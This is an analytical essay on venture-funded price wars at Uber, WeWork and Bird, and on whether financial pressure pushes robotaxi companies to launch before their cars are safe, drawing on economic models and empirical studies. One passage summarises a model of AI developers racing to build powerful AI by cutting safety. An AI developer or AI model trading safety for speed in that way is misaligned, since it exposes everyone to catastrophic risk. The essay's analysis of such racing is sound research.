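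Early investors also have little time to wait for profits. A venture fund typically lasts ten years, and its managers spend part of that time choosing startups and arranging to sell their stakes. That leaves a startup five or six years to grow, which is rarely enough to win a price war and then earn back the losses.

Uber's first service used luxury cars and cost one and a half times as much as a taxi. In 2011 the venture firm Benchmark invested $9 million in the company. Sidecar and Lyft then began letting people drive passengers in their own cars. Uber asked San Francisco's regulators to shut both services down, and copied them when the city did nothing. Since passengers and drivers could easily switch between apps, Uber competed on price, and by 2014 it was advertising rides at half the price of a taxi.

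Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors before it went public. Its operating loss grew from $644 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2015 and $3 billion in 2016, then peaked at $4.1 billion in 2017 and fell to $3 billion in 2018. These losses total about $12 billion, which includes spending on research and expansion abroad as well as on cheap rides.

Uber's bankers had talked of a stock-market value of $120 billion, but the company listed in May 2019 at $82.4 billion, and its shares fell by more than 7% on the first day. But Benchmark had sold $900 million of its shares the year before, and its return came to about $5.8 billion, some 640 times its investment. (*The $234 billion venture capital sector sometimes uses an illegal pricing strategy* (Hagy, 2023) gives the investment as $12 million, which would make the return about 480 times.) Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and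 former chief executive, sold $1.4 billion of shares at around the same time as Benchmark. A sale like that also makes a founder more willing to take risks, because part of the fortune is already in cash.

Investors who bought later earned much lower returns. Uber listed at $45 a share, and ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) gives a share price of about $67, a gain of roughly 5% a year over seven and a half years. Unlike Benchmark, these investors needed Uber to make money.

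### WeWork and Bird

Wansley and Weinstein describe two other companies that never made the expected profits. WeWork rents offices on long leases, fits them out and sells short-term memberships. It had raised over $12 billion by 2019 and spent much of it undercutting other shared offices. The owner of one rival, Blankspaces, was just getting by charging $550 a month for a desk, and had to cut the price to $450 and then $350 after WeWork arrived.

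When WeWork planned to list its shares in 2019, it had to publish its accounts, which showed a loss of $1.69 billion for 2018. Investors had recently valued the company at $47 billion, but they lost confidence and WeWork canceled the listing. It listed two years later at a value of $9.5 billion, which had fallen below $2 billion by late 2022. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that joined late, had invested or lent more than $20 billion and lost most of it. Benchmark, an early investor, had already sold shares for $315.5 million, about 15 times their cost.

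Bird, which rented out electric scooters, filled sidewalks with them so that customers would always find one nearby, and it spread to 120 cities within fourteen months. But rivals could buy the same scooters, and Bird reported a net loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder sold $44 million of shares in June 2018, less than a year after the first scooters appeared. Bird and WeWork both filed for bankruptcy in late 2023.

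Unlike Uber, neither company had an expensive workforce that software could plausibly replace. WeWork nevertheless presented itself as a technology company. In its listing document, it credited about 1,000 engineers, designers and scientists for its low costs and used the word "technology" 110 times. Wansley and Weinstein think that this kind of branding makes losses look less suspicious, since people expect a startup to lose money while it develops something new. A driverless-car program could do the same for a taxi company, whether or not its managers believe in the program.

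### Were these companies trying to drive out rivals?

One objection to the theory of venture predation is that late investors who keep losing money on companies like these should stop buying, which would leave the early funds with no reason to pay for a price war. Wansley and Weinstein reply that the late investors' mistake is obvious only in hindsight. In 2014 the technology analyst Ben Thompson thought Uber was well on its way to a monopoly. Uber lost many customers to Lyft only after a series of scandals in 2017 and 2018, which a more responsible chief executive might have avoided.

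A small chance of a monopoly can also justify a high price for a company. If a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $500 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $50 billion, so paying $40 billion for it is a reasonable bet.

Events since 2023 support this reply, at least for Uber. Before Uber went public, its executives told investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once "competitive pressures" eased. The closest measure Uber now publishes, profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, was about 20% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

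Intent to exclude competitors is harder to establish, since startups can have honest reasons to sell below cost. Wansley and Weinstein argue that these companies' prices were predatory because the companies aimed them at particular rivals and kept them low for years. Uber employees created fake Lyft accounts to learn what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, so that Uber could outbid it. WeWork opened offices within a few blocks of its competitors and offered their tenants months of free rent.

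These tactics show which rivals the companies were targeting, but not what they expected to gain. A company that only needed more drivers would also outbid Lyft for them. Bird is the weakest of the three examples because it began raising prices after about sixteen months and lost much of its money by buying too many scooters.

The length of Uber's price war is better evidence that investors expected a monopoly. Uber went on subsidizing rides long after it had enough drivers and passengers for the service to work, so the need to attract them cannot explain all of the losses. But neither Uber nor Lyft could stop first without losing customers to the other, and Uber stated in its listing document that it would generally match competitors' discounts even at a loss. Strong competition may therefore have prolonged the losses even if no one expected a monopoly.

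Wansley made a milder claim in an interview with Hagy, saying he doubted that most venture investors set out to win through predatory pricing. He called it a "fallback strategy" that becomes attractive once a startup is growing and finds that its customers care mostly about price. He and Weinstein think it is fairly rare.

By 2017, Uber had huge losses, investors who had paid a high price for their shares, and customers who were used to fares below cost. This put pressure on the company whatever the reason for the cheap rides, although its intentions toward Lyft matter a great deal in an antitrust case.

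### How Uber and Lyft became profitable

The price of a ride on Uber or Lyft rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, according to a CNBC report that Wansley and Weinstein cite. A driver shortage caused part of the increase, so the companies did not keep all the extra money. They had also become a stable duopoly, with Uber holding about three quarters of the US market and Lyft one quarter, and neither had much reason to restart the price war. Recoupment in the legal sense requires fares above the competitive level, and it remains unclear whether theirs are.

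Uber could also have kept a larger share of each fare. Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Cars Will Not Save Uber* summarizes internal figures leaked to the news site The Information in 2017, which showed that Uber needed 23% of the average US fare to break even and was getting between 20% and 23%. Uber took as little as 15% from drivers who had joined early and typically took 25% from new drivers on its standard service, so its average share would rise as the early drivers left. Kalanick also wanted to cut the weekly bonuses that Uber paid drivers.

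The gap was at most 60 cents on a $20 trip, but that figure covers only the United States. The company as a whole lost $4.1 billion that year.

Uber now puts its share of US fares at around 20%, no higher than it was then. Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on whether booking fees and insurance count toward Uber's part. But Uber can earn more per trip without taking a larger percentage. If it keeps 20% of a $10 fare, it gets $2. If the fare rises by 92% to $19.20, the same 20% is $3.84, while the cost of running the app for that trip hardly changes.

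The driver also gets more in this example, $15.36 instead of $8. This doesn't mean drivers' pay nearly doubled, because many were receiving bonuses before and all have to pay for their cars and fuel. Higher fares may also mean fewer passengers and more unpaid waiting. Uber's published totals don't show how much of its recovery came at drivers' expense, because gross bookings, its main measure of sales, combines what drivers and restaurants earn with what Uber keeps.

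Delivery made Uber much larger. *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026) reports that delivery bookings grew by 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and were within $1 billion of ride bookings, which grew by 18%. A company that sells grocery delivery as well as rides can spread its software and office costs over more sales.

Uber also got rid of unprofitable ride and food-delivery businesses abroad under Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber investors pressuring CEO to revamp the self-driving division* (2020).

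Uber's operating income turned positive in 2023 and reached $1.06 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In the third quarter of 2026, it was $1.4 billion, on revenue of $14.8 billion and gross bookings of $59.8 billion, according to a summary of the company's filing (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). Net income was lower, at $512 million, partly because Uber's investments in other companies lost value.

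In 2023 Wansley and Weinstein thought it possible that ride-hailing had never made economic sense, and that too few people would pay what a ride costs. Uber's results make this unlikely, although its delivery business makes them an imperfect test. Lyft is a better test because it depends much more on rides. In 2018, the year before it went public, Lyft had an operating loss of $978 million. It made its first annual profit in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 its operating margin was 2.6%, up from 0.2% a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Lyft’s (NASDAQ:LYFT) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates, Increases Its Active Riders* (2026).

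In the next quarter Lyft returned to an operating loss, of $19.4 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this to $117.9 million that the company set aside for legal, tax and regulatory costs. Without that charge, Lyft would have had an operating profit of about $98 million. Its managers warned that there could be more such charges, so this one probably shouldn't be treated as a one-time event. Rides alone can apparently support a company, but not a very profitable one. Lyft was worth about $6.3 billion on the stock market in August 2026, down from $26 billion on its first day of trading.

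Earning back past losses takes much longer than reaching a profit. If investors want a 10% annual return, the amount needed to make up for Uber's operating losses from 2014 to 2018 will reach about $30 billion by the end of 2026. With profits of $1.4 billion a quarter, Uber would need about eight more years to cover it, since the remaining amount would keep growing by 10% a year. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out the losses from 2019 to 2022 and the profits since then, and counts delivery profits toward losses made mostly on rides.

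Uber's managers were also deliberately holding back the growth of its profit margin in 2025 to pay for cheaper rides, membership offers and driverless cars, according to Fintool, a site that summarizes company results. Uber now pays for its discounts out of its own earnings, so it no longer depends on new investment to keep going.

### Did Uber need driverless cars?

Business Insider's *Uber isn't sure if it can 'remain a viable business'* reproduces an August 2016 interview in which Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, explained what he meant by calling driverless cars "existential" for the company. He said they were coming whatever Uber did, because Google and others were working on them, and that the future would pass Uber by if it took no part. "I have to be tied for first at the least," he added.

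He gave a similar explanation in court in 2018, during Waymo's trade secrets lawsuit against Uber. He had already said it two years earlier, so he did not make it up for the trial. Uber's lawyers went further in 2017, when Waymo asked the court to stop some of Uber's work. They argued that this would harm Uber's efforts "to remain a viable business", though a company fighting a court order has good reason to exaggerate the damage.

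Wansley and Weinstein think Kalanick's real aim was to eliminate the cost of drivers. Wansley knew the industry from the inside because he had been the chief lawyer of nuTonomy, a driverless-car startup. But he and Weinstein infer Kalanick's motive from Uber's losses and cite no internal document that records it.

The two explanations are less different than they look. If a rival can provide a trip for $10 because it has no driver to pay, Uber will lose its passengers if it keeps charging $20. That would be true even if Uber had been profitable instead of losing $12 billion, so the word "existential" is weak evidence that past losses drove the program. The losses did make the danger more urgent, since Uber had no profits to draw on while it caught up.

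According to the employee who described the figures in the 2017 leak, Uber's long-term profit margin was estimated to rise by at most five percentage points if it removed drivers. Uber would no longer pay the driver $16 of a $20 fare, but someone would have to buy and maintain the cars that drivers now supply. The estimate also allowed for future regulation, and competition would probably push fares down too.

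Five percentage points could still be a lot of money for a business with thin margins. Jalopnik's summary leaves unclear whether the estimate refers to a share of the fare or of the portion Uber keeps. A share of the fare would be $1 on a $20 trip. At Uber's present volume of rides, roughly $29 billion a quarter, that comes to nearly $1.5 billion, about as much as the whole company's operating income. A share of the $4 that Uber keeps would be 20 cents a trip, or about $300 million a quarter. The estimate also dates from 2017, when nobody had run a large driverless fleet.

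How much Uber had to grow also depended on which investors it was trying to satisfy. In MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s Other Big Problem* (2017), the business professor Arun Sundararajan argued that Uber could scale back its work on driverless cars and still return several hundred times what its early investors had put in. This turned out to be right. But private investors at the time valued Uber at around $60 billion, and anyone buying at that price would need it to grow far beyond the taxi business. Sundararajan thought this meant replacing private cars even in rural areas, which Uber could not afford to do with paid drivers.

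A high share price can create a need for automation, but past losses do not. Uber could become profitable by raising fares in cities and delivering meals, but it could not become the first trillion-dollar company that way. Sundararajan thought it might do so with driverless cars.

### The dispute over Uber's self-driving unit

By September 2020, when Bloomberg News described the dispute, Uber's self-driving unit had cost over $2.5 billion. It was spending about $500 million a year and was likely to run out of money by the end of 2021. Uber had already brought in outside money in 2019, when it turned the unit into a separate company with its own investors, including SoftBank and the carmaker Toyota.

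The unit had made little progress despite the money spent on it. It was running fewer than ten cars a week on public roads. In Washington the cars had their self-driving system switched off, and in Pittsburgh people did most of the driving. A software change that should have taken six months was going to take more than eighteen, and early in 2020 some cars with the new software lost computing power and stopped after a few hundred yards. The unit's staff were also demoralized, partly because one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

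SoftBank and Benchmark, Uber's two largest shareholders at the time, privately urged its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to find more outside investors for the company's self-driving unit and rethink the unit's strategy. Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, wanted Uber to publish the unit's software so that any programmer could work on it. He expected this to speed up development and raise Uber's share price by as much as 20%. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, thought the idea was too complicated.

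These investors had strong financial reasons to want a driverless taxi quickly, but nothing in the account suggests that they pushed Uber to put one on the road before it was ready. They wanted someone else to share the cost of developing it. Investors who need profits soon may well prefer to drop an expensive project that is years from earning anything.

The episode is a limited test because Uber had no car close to ready. SoftBank and Benchmark might have asked for something different if Uber had been choosing between launching in three months and launching in twelve. The dispute also came after the fatal crash, when everyone at the company could see the risks of moving too fast.

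Uber agreed to sell its driverless-vehicle unit to Aurora, a company in the same field, in December 2020. Lyft agreed to sell its own unit to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021. Both sales came at least two years before the seller's first profitable year, so neither company needed to own a driverless system to become profitable. Giving up the research helped because it immediately removed a large cost.

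Despite the sales, the companies may once have believed they needed autonomy. A manager in 2016 could not know that passengers would accept much higher fares, or that a pandemic would help turn food delivery into half of Uber's business. The belief that they needed autonomy turned out to be wrong, but it could still have affected decisions about testing and launch dates.

### Who pays for the robotaxis now

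Uber and Lyft still offer robotaxi rides, but in cars that other companies develop. Lyft was doing this before it sold its self-driving unit. By September 2020, it had provided more than 100,000 rides in Las Vegas in vehicles from the driverless-car developer Motional. Uber's partners include Waymo, the chipmaker Nvidia and the carmaker Stellantis.

Szumski calls such deals "asset-light" and considers them the best arrangement for Uber. In the purest version, the developer pays for years of research, and the developer or a fleet owner buys the cars and loses money when they sit idle. Uber supplies passengers through its app and takes a share of the fare. If the technology fails, Uber can send the passengers a car with a driver.

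The arrangement also shifts much of the decision about safety to the developer, which knows how the system performs and has to judge when to remove the monitor, although Uber can refuse to put the car on its app. Investors who are impatient to recover the cost of developing the system will put pressure on the developer, which may have no other income. In return, Uber gives up part of the reward, because a partner that has paid for the car and the software will want most of the money that used to go to the driver.

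Robotaxis have so far contributed very little to Uber's profits. Uber expects to have 700 on its app by the end of 2026 and, according to ABC Bourse, more than 2,000 by 2027. Even if each of the 700 made 25 trips a day, they would make about 1.6 million trips a quarter, compared with Uber's total of 4.1 billion, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026.

Uber may not be able to leave the costs of driverless cars to others for much longer. Waymo has increasingly been entering new US cities without a partner, and Szumski thinks this makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance the cars itself. A shortage of drivers abroad, partly due to high fuel prices, could also force Uber to adopt them sooner than it would like, which he thinks might make each trip less profitable, at least at first. A company that rushed into robotaxis for that reason would be adding to its costs to keep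 its service running.

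## Why would losses already made hurry a launch?

Uber lost about $12 billion between 2014 and 2018, and nothing it later did with driverless cars could recover that money. Economists call such costs sunk. A rational manager ignores them and compares only the future results of each choice, so past losses seem to give no reason to launch a robotaxi sooner. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer wrote that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions." They were criticizing a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before protesters could challenge a plant's license, on the assumption that nobody sensible would stop the work after that.

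Losses can still affect a launch indirectly. They use up cash, so the company may be unable to pay for a delay, and they may force it to accept funding contracts that reward a launch. They also change what investors believe about the company's prospects, and managers may fail to treat them as sunk. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that much of what looks like a sunk-cost fallacy is rational, because past spending carries information, affects reputations and leaves people with less money and time.

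If they are right, a company's bank balance matters more than its past losses. Two companies that each have a year's cash left face much the same decision about when to launch, even if one has lost $1 billion and the other $10 billion.

### A launch decision in numbers

Suppose a company must choose whether to take the monitors out of its robotaxis now or in a year. The numbers are illustrative. Launching now has an 80% chance of success, which would make the business worth $10 billion. Otherwise the cars cause $15 billion of harm and the business is worth nothing. Waiting costs $2 billion and raises the chance of success to 95%.

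The table gives the average result in billions of dollars for four versions of this company.

| The company's situation | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Has the $2 billion and pays for all harm | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 15 = 5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 − 2 = 6.75 |
| Has the $2 billion but can lose only $1 billion in a crash | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 1 = 7.8 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 − 2 = 7.45 |
| Pays for all harm but has a 60% chance of raising the $2 billion | 5 | 0.60 × 6.75 = 4.05 |
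| Can lose only $1 billion and has a 60% chance of raising the $2 billion | 7.8 | 0.60 × 7.45 = 4.47 |

Only the company in the top row waits. If it has already lost $12 billion, both of its figures fall by $12 billion, and waiting is still better by $1.75 billion. The others launch because they would bear only part of the harm or may not survive the delay.

These choices depend on the amounts. A company with the money to wait will do so if it has more than about $3.3 billion to lose in a crash. One that pays for all harm will wait if its chance of raising the money is above 74%. The table also values a company without funding at zero, which is too low if someone would buy its technology, as Aurora bought Uber's. With a 60% chance of raising the money, waiting would be the better choice if a buyer would pay about $2.4 billion.

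Launching now probably fails the waiting test. A year's delay cuts the expected harm from $3 billion to $0.75 billion, so an early launch would pass only if robotaxis could prevent more than $2.25 billion of harm by ordinary drivers in that year.

The example unrealistically assumes that managers know the odds. If the managers of the fully funded, fully liable company believe that the chance of success is above 87% when it is really 80%, they will launch too. A company that badly needs good news may be more likely to make that mistake.

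### Running out of money while waiting

Waiting has a value of its own when a decision is hard to reverse, because the company may learn something that changes its mind. Boyle and Guthrie (2001), in *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity*, start from a standard model of this. A project costs $100, and its value moves up and down unpredictably. Investing as soon as the value passes $100 would be a mistake, because the value might soon fall again. The company does best to wait until the value reaches

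cost × β / (β − 1)

where β is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the project's value becomes more uncertain. With Boyle and Guthrie's figures, β is about 1.8, and a company with unlimited funds waits until the project is worth about $220.

They then suppose that the company has to pay out of its own cash, which also varies unpredictably. If it waits, its cash may fall below $100, and then it can't invest at all. A company with exactly $100 in cash invests once the project is worth $141. One with $150 waits until the project is worth $180, and one with $250 waits until it is worth $200. The lack of secure funding also makes the right to do the project less valuable. When the project's value is $100, that right is worth $4.33 to the company with $100 in cash, instead of $8.06.

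A company should therefore wait if it is unsure what its project will be worth, but hurry if it is unsure of its own funding. A company with less than $100 doesn't invest, however good the project is, so a severe shortage of money prevents a launch that a milder shortage would have hastened.

Boyle and Guthrie's model probably understates the pressure on a startup to launch early. The company in the model earns a little on average while it waits, whereas a company with investor-subsidized losses gets poorer every month. But investing "too early" in the model means only that the shareholders get less than they could have. Investing too early becomes a safety problem if the project's value is low because the technology doesn't work well yet.

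Companies can protect themselves against losing access to funding by holding more cash. *Capital Supply Uncertainty, Cash Holdings* links cash reserves to this risk and cites a rise in cash from 10.5% of the average US industrial company's assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006.

Hellmann and Puri (2000), in *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, found that Silicon Valley startups with venture capital took significantly less time to bring a product to market, especially if the product was new rather than an imitation. This doesn't show that they launched too early, because money and advice can help a company build faster without cutting corners, and investors may prefer companies that are nearly ready to launch.

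### Contracts and pay that reward a launch

Milestone funding can change the decision even for a company that has enough cash. Suppose investors promise the company in the top row of the table another $2 billion if it launches this year and nothing if it launches later. Launching now is then worth 7, and waiting is worth 6.75. If the investors would pay the $2 billion whenever the company launched, a delay would cost it only the interest, and it would still wait unless it needed the money to survive. The contract's wording therefore matters a great deal for a company like Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which had milestone funding. A contract that paid out when an outside auditor was satisfied with the cars' safety would give the company much less reason to hurry.

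Even without such a clause, founders have to persuade investors to keep paying. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model a venture investor who can abandon a project between payments. The founder responds with "window dressing", making short-term results look better than they are. As a remedy, they propose a security that the investor can convert into shares. If results look very good, the investor converts, leaving the founder with a smaller part of the company and so less to gain from exaggerating.

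A robotaxi company might send a few empty cars along an easy route before a board meeting to make its progress look better, which is fairly harmless. It is much more dangerous to hide bad test results, or to open a service across a whole city because investors want to see growth.

Investors can also steer a company toward the quickest project. ProMarket describes Acerta, a drug startup that couldn't afford to develop its main compound for two cancers at once. One cancer was common, but a competitor already had a drug on the market, while the other was rarer and offered a faster route to approval. Specialized venture investors often influence such decisions and sometimes override the company. But the faster route still required the regulator's approval, so the investors' impatience didn't necessarily lower the standard of evidence.

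Swaying a manager takes far less money than swaying a company. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of the fully funded company gains $1.75 million if it waits to launch. A $2 million bonus for launching this year outweighs that gain, even though the early launch costs the company $1.75 billion. Elon Musk's pay award at Tesla depends partly on the number of robotaxis in operation, although his large shareholding also gives him a lot to lose.

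### Gambling with other people's money

A company in trouble may take risks because someone else will bear most of the loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would favor investments with a small chance of a large return, because most of the gains would go to the owner and most of the losses to the lenders.

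Suppose a company owes $100 million and can choose between two projects. The safe one will leave it with either $120 million or $100 million, and the risky one with either $200 million or $20 million. The two outcomes of each project are equally likely, so both projects are worth $110 million on average. After paying the lenders, the owners get an average of $10 million from the safe project and $50 million from the risky one. The lenders' average falls from $100 million to $60 million. If the company also had $500 million in cash, the lenders would be repaid in full either way, and the owners would gain nothing on average by choosing the risky project. Past losses matter because they use up that cash.

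Lenders know this, so they charge more or attach conditions. The evidence that companies gamble anyway is mixed. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, whose accounts separate exploratory drilling from the development of known fields. Exploration is riskier, since 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells. But the companies put a smaller share of their investment into exploration as their debts grew. That share was 21.6% lower in years when debt was in the top quarter of the sample. The cuts were largest where banks had imposed stricter financial conditions, and Gilje thinks companies also want to protect their reputation with lenders.

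*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) compared US industrial companies hit by hurricanes with others that escaped. After a hurricane, companies in moderate financial trouble moved into riskier lines of business. These were poor investments and made the companies more likely to fail over the next ten years. Companies in severe trouble did not make such moves, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had taken control. Chen and Duchin found that companies in distress also gamble less visibly, by buying risky financial assets that pass for cash reserves.

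These results don't transfer easily to robotaxis. Many startups raise most of their money by selling shares, so they have no bank to restrain them, and their investors often want more risk. Exploratory drilling does resemble research, though, since both cost money now and may earn nothing for years. An oil company that runs short of cash drills fewer exploratory wells, and a taxi company may likewise cut its driverless program, as Uber did when it sold its self-driving unit.

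### Harm that the company cannot pay for

The people a robotaxi hits are also creditors, if a court awards them damages, but they never agreed to lend and can't charge a higher rate for the risk. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes

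x + p(x) × L

In the simplest case, a company whose assets A are smaller than L instead minimizes

x + p(x) × A

because A is all it can lose. Each dollar spent on care saves the company less than it saves the potential victims, so the company spends too little. If A is small enough, it spends nothing. It may also enter a dangerous business that it would have avoided if it had to pay for all the harm.

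This assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives a company with modest assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability. In the launch example, suppose a court would consider a launch now negligent and a launch next year careful. The company then waits if it has more than $2.5 billion to lose, compared with about $3.3 billion under strict liability.

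Insurance can solve the problem or make it worse. If an insurer covers all the harm and charges a fair premium, the premium is $3 billion if the company launches now and $0.75 billion if it waits. Launching now is again worth $5 billion to the company and waiting is worth $6.75 billion, so it waits. But if the insurer cannot judge the system's safety and charges the same premium either way, launching now is worth $8 billion before the premium and waiting is worth $7.5 billion, so the company launches. Shavell also pointed out that a company with few assets has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. Robotaxi insurers can at least inspect mileage and crash records, although these are poor predictors of how safe new software will be.

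A company with hundreds of millions of dollars can pay the damages from a single car crash, so harm exceeding its assets is probably a minor issue in that case. It has more to fear from losing its permit and its customers. That risk is a strong reason to wait if the company has a valuable reputation or another business to protect. In the second row of the table, the company would wait if a failed launch also destroyed more than about $2.3 billion of its other business. A startup with one product and six months of cash has much less to protect.

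### Managers who cannot let a project go

Some managers seem to make the mistake that Arkes and Blumer criticized. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* examines takeovers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the signing and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more than it had planned, for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these accidental cost increases reduced the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8–9%. The effect was 30–50% smaller after the chief executive who made the deal had left.

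This kind of attachment keeps a project alive but doesn't necessarily hurry its launch. A chief executive who can't bear to write off a driverless program might give its engineers another three years. Attachment hurries the launch only if the executive expects someone else, such as the board, to cancel the program unless it has something to show.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) examines a decision closer to a launch. It follows 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, to Phase II, which begin to test whether it works. Their Phase II results were much less promising. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves, so a shortage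 of money is unlikely to explain it. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers did not want to give up their only viable drug. A robotaxi startup with one product and plenty of money could push ahead with a launch for the same reason.

### Launching early without any losses to recover

A profitable company may also launch an unfinished product. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can release a product with bugs and repair it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so the company profits by releasing early, building a large market and spreading the cost of repairs over more customers. This advantage disappears with physical goods, because each extra unit costs money to repair.

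A monopolist in the model releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers would benefit from having the product sooner. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs and more patching afterwards.

*Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 extension of the model to online services, found that a company that runs its own software releases it earlier, with more defects, and repairs a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays for more of the failures. A robotaxi company also runs its own software and pays for more of its failures.

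A robotaxi company can also send a correction to its whole fleet at little cost. This can prevent similar crashes, but it doesn't help anyone already injured. The argument that society benefits from an earlier release is therefore much weaker for cars, which also endanger people who never chose to use them.

Fear of a rival can also hurry a launch. Suppose the company in the top row of the table thinks waiting might let a rival launch first, which would halve the value of success to $5 billion. If the chance of this is above about 37%, launching now is the better choice, even though the company has ample cash and would pay for all the harm.

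*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A number e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

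If there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Halving e removes the risk for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability.

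The model doesn't include cash or investors, so even well-funded teams race. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that reducing safety always increases speed. Both assumptions are doubtful for robotaxis, since a second company can enter the same city and a serious crash can set the leader back by years.

Competition can even slow companies down. In *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) showed that two companies deciding when to enter a market may race to be first, or may each wait for the other. Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. If a company can learn from a rival's robotaxis whether passengers want the service, it has a good reason to let the rival launch first.

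### Observations that would separate the explanations

A change in funding unrelated to the cars would be the most useful evidence of whether companies launch early because they are running out of money or because they are racing rivals. If money becomes scarce for every startup at once, companies with six months of cash should bring their launches forward more than similar companies with three years of cash. Competition alone wouldn't explain that difference, and it should ease if some rivals close. A large new investment should let a company that was hurrying to survive postpone its launch or keep its monitors for longer, whereas a company that was racing would probably use the money to go faster.

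If the main rival withdraws and the company keeps its launch date despite new doubts about safety, the rival was probably not the reason for the hurry. If a profitable company with no subsidized product launches on equally thin evidence, losses aren't needed to explain a hurried launch, although they may still have added to the pressure at other companies.

The kind of launch also provides clues to the company's motive. A company that needs to cut its operating losses has to remove the monitors from a large part of its fleet, since removing them from a few cars saves very little. A company seeking a milestone payment has reason to do exactly what the contract requires, shortly before the deadline. One that mainly wants to beat a rival may enter new cities with the monitors still on board. A burst of launches just before a stock-market listing, or near the end of the main investor's ten-year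 fund, would suggest that investors want to sell their shares.

Comparing companies with the same cash and monthly spending but very different past losses would help show whether those losses themselves hurry a launch. If the companies that have lost more launch sooner, their managers may be trying to recover the money, or their investors may have lost patience. If a new chief executive postpones the launch when the runway hasn't changed, that would suggest past losses influenced the previous one.

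Comparing rich and poor companies would be misleading, because poor engineering both makes a system less reliable and drives investors away. Companies that are short of money may therefore have worse launches even if the shortage never influenced a decision. Aretz and colleagues avoided this problem by using hurricanes, and Guenzel by using stock-market movements. For a driverless-car program, the equivalent might be a budget cut that the parent company makes because of trouble in an unrelated business.

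## Does financial pressure make companies less safe in other industries?

Financial pressure usually makes companies less safe, though not by much. Airlines, factories and other businesses that are short of money typically have 5–15% more accidents, injuries or recalls. Nearly all the evidence comes from established companies running existing operations, so it may not apply to decisions about when to launch something new.

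*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes an ideal experiment that would give extra money at random to one of two identical companies and see whether its injury rate falls. Nobody can run that experiment, and comparing rich companies with poor ones can mislead in several ways. Heavy machinery injures people and is also good security for a loan, so companies that own a lot of it may have both more injuries and more debt. Bad managers may both lose money and run dangerous plants. Fast-growing companies use up cash and have many inexperienced workers, which is a particular problem for studies of startups. Injuries also cost money, so they may be causing the financial pressure. The better studies each avoid some of these problems.

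### Airlines in good years and bad

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. In her model,

accidents per thousand departures = exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience, the year, and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash can lower the margin in the year it happens, which could make low profit look like the cause of the crash.

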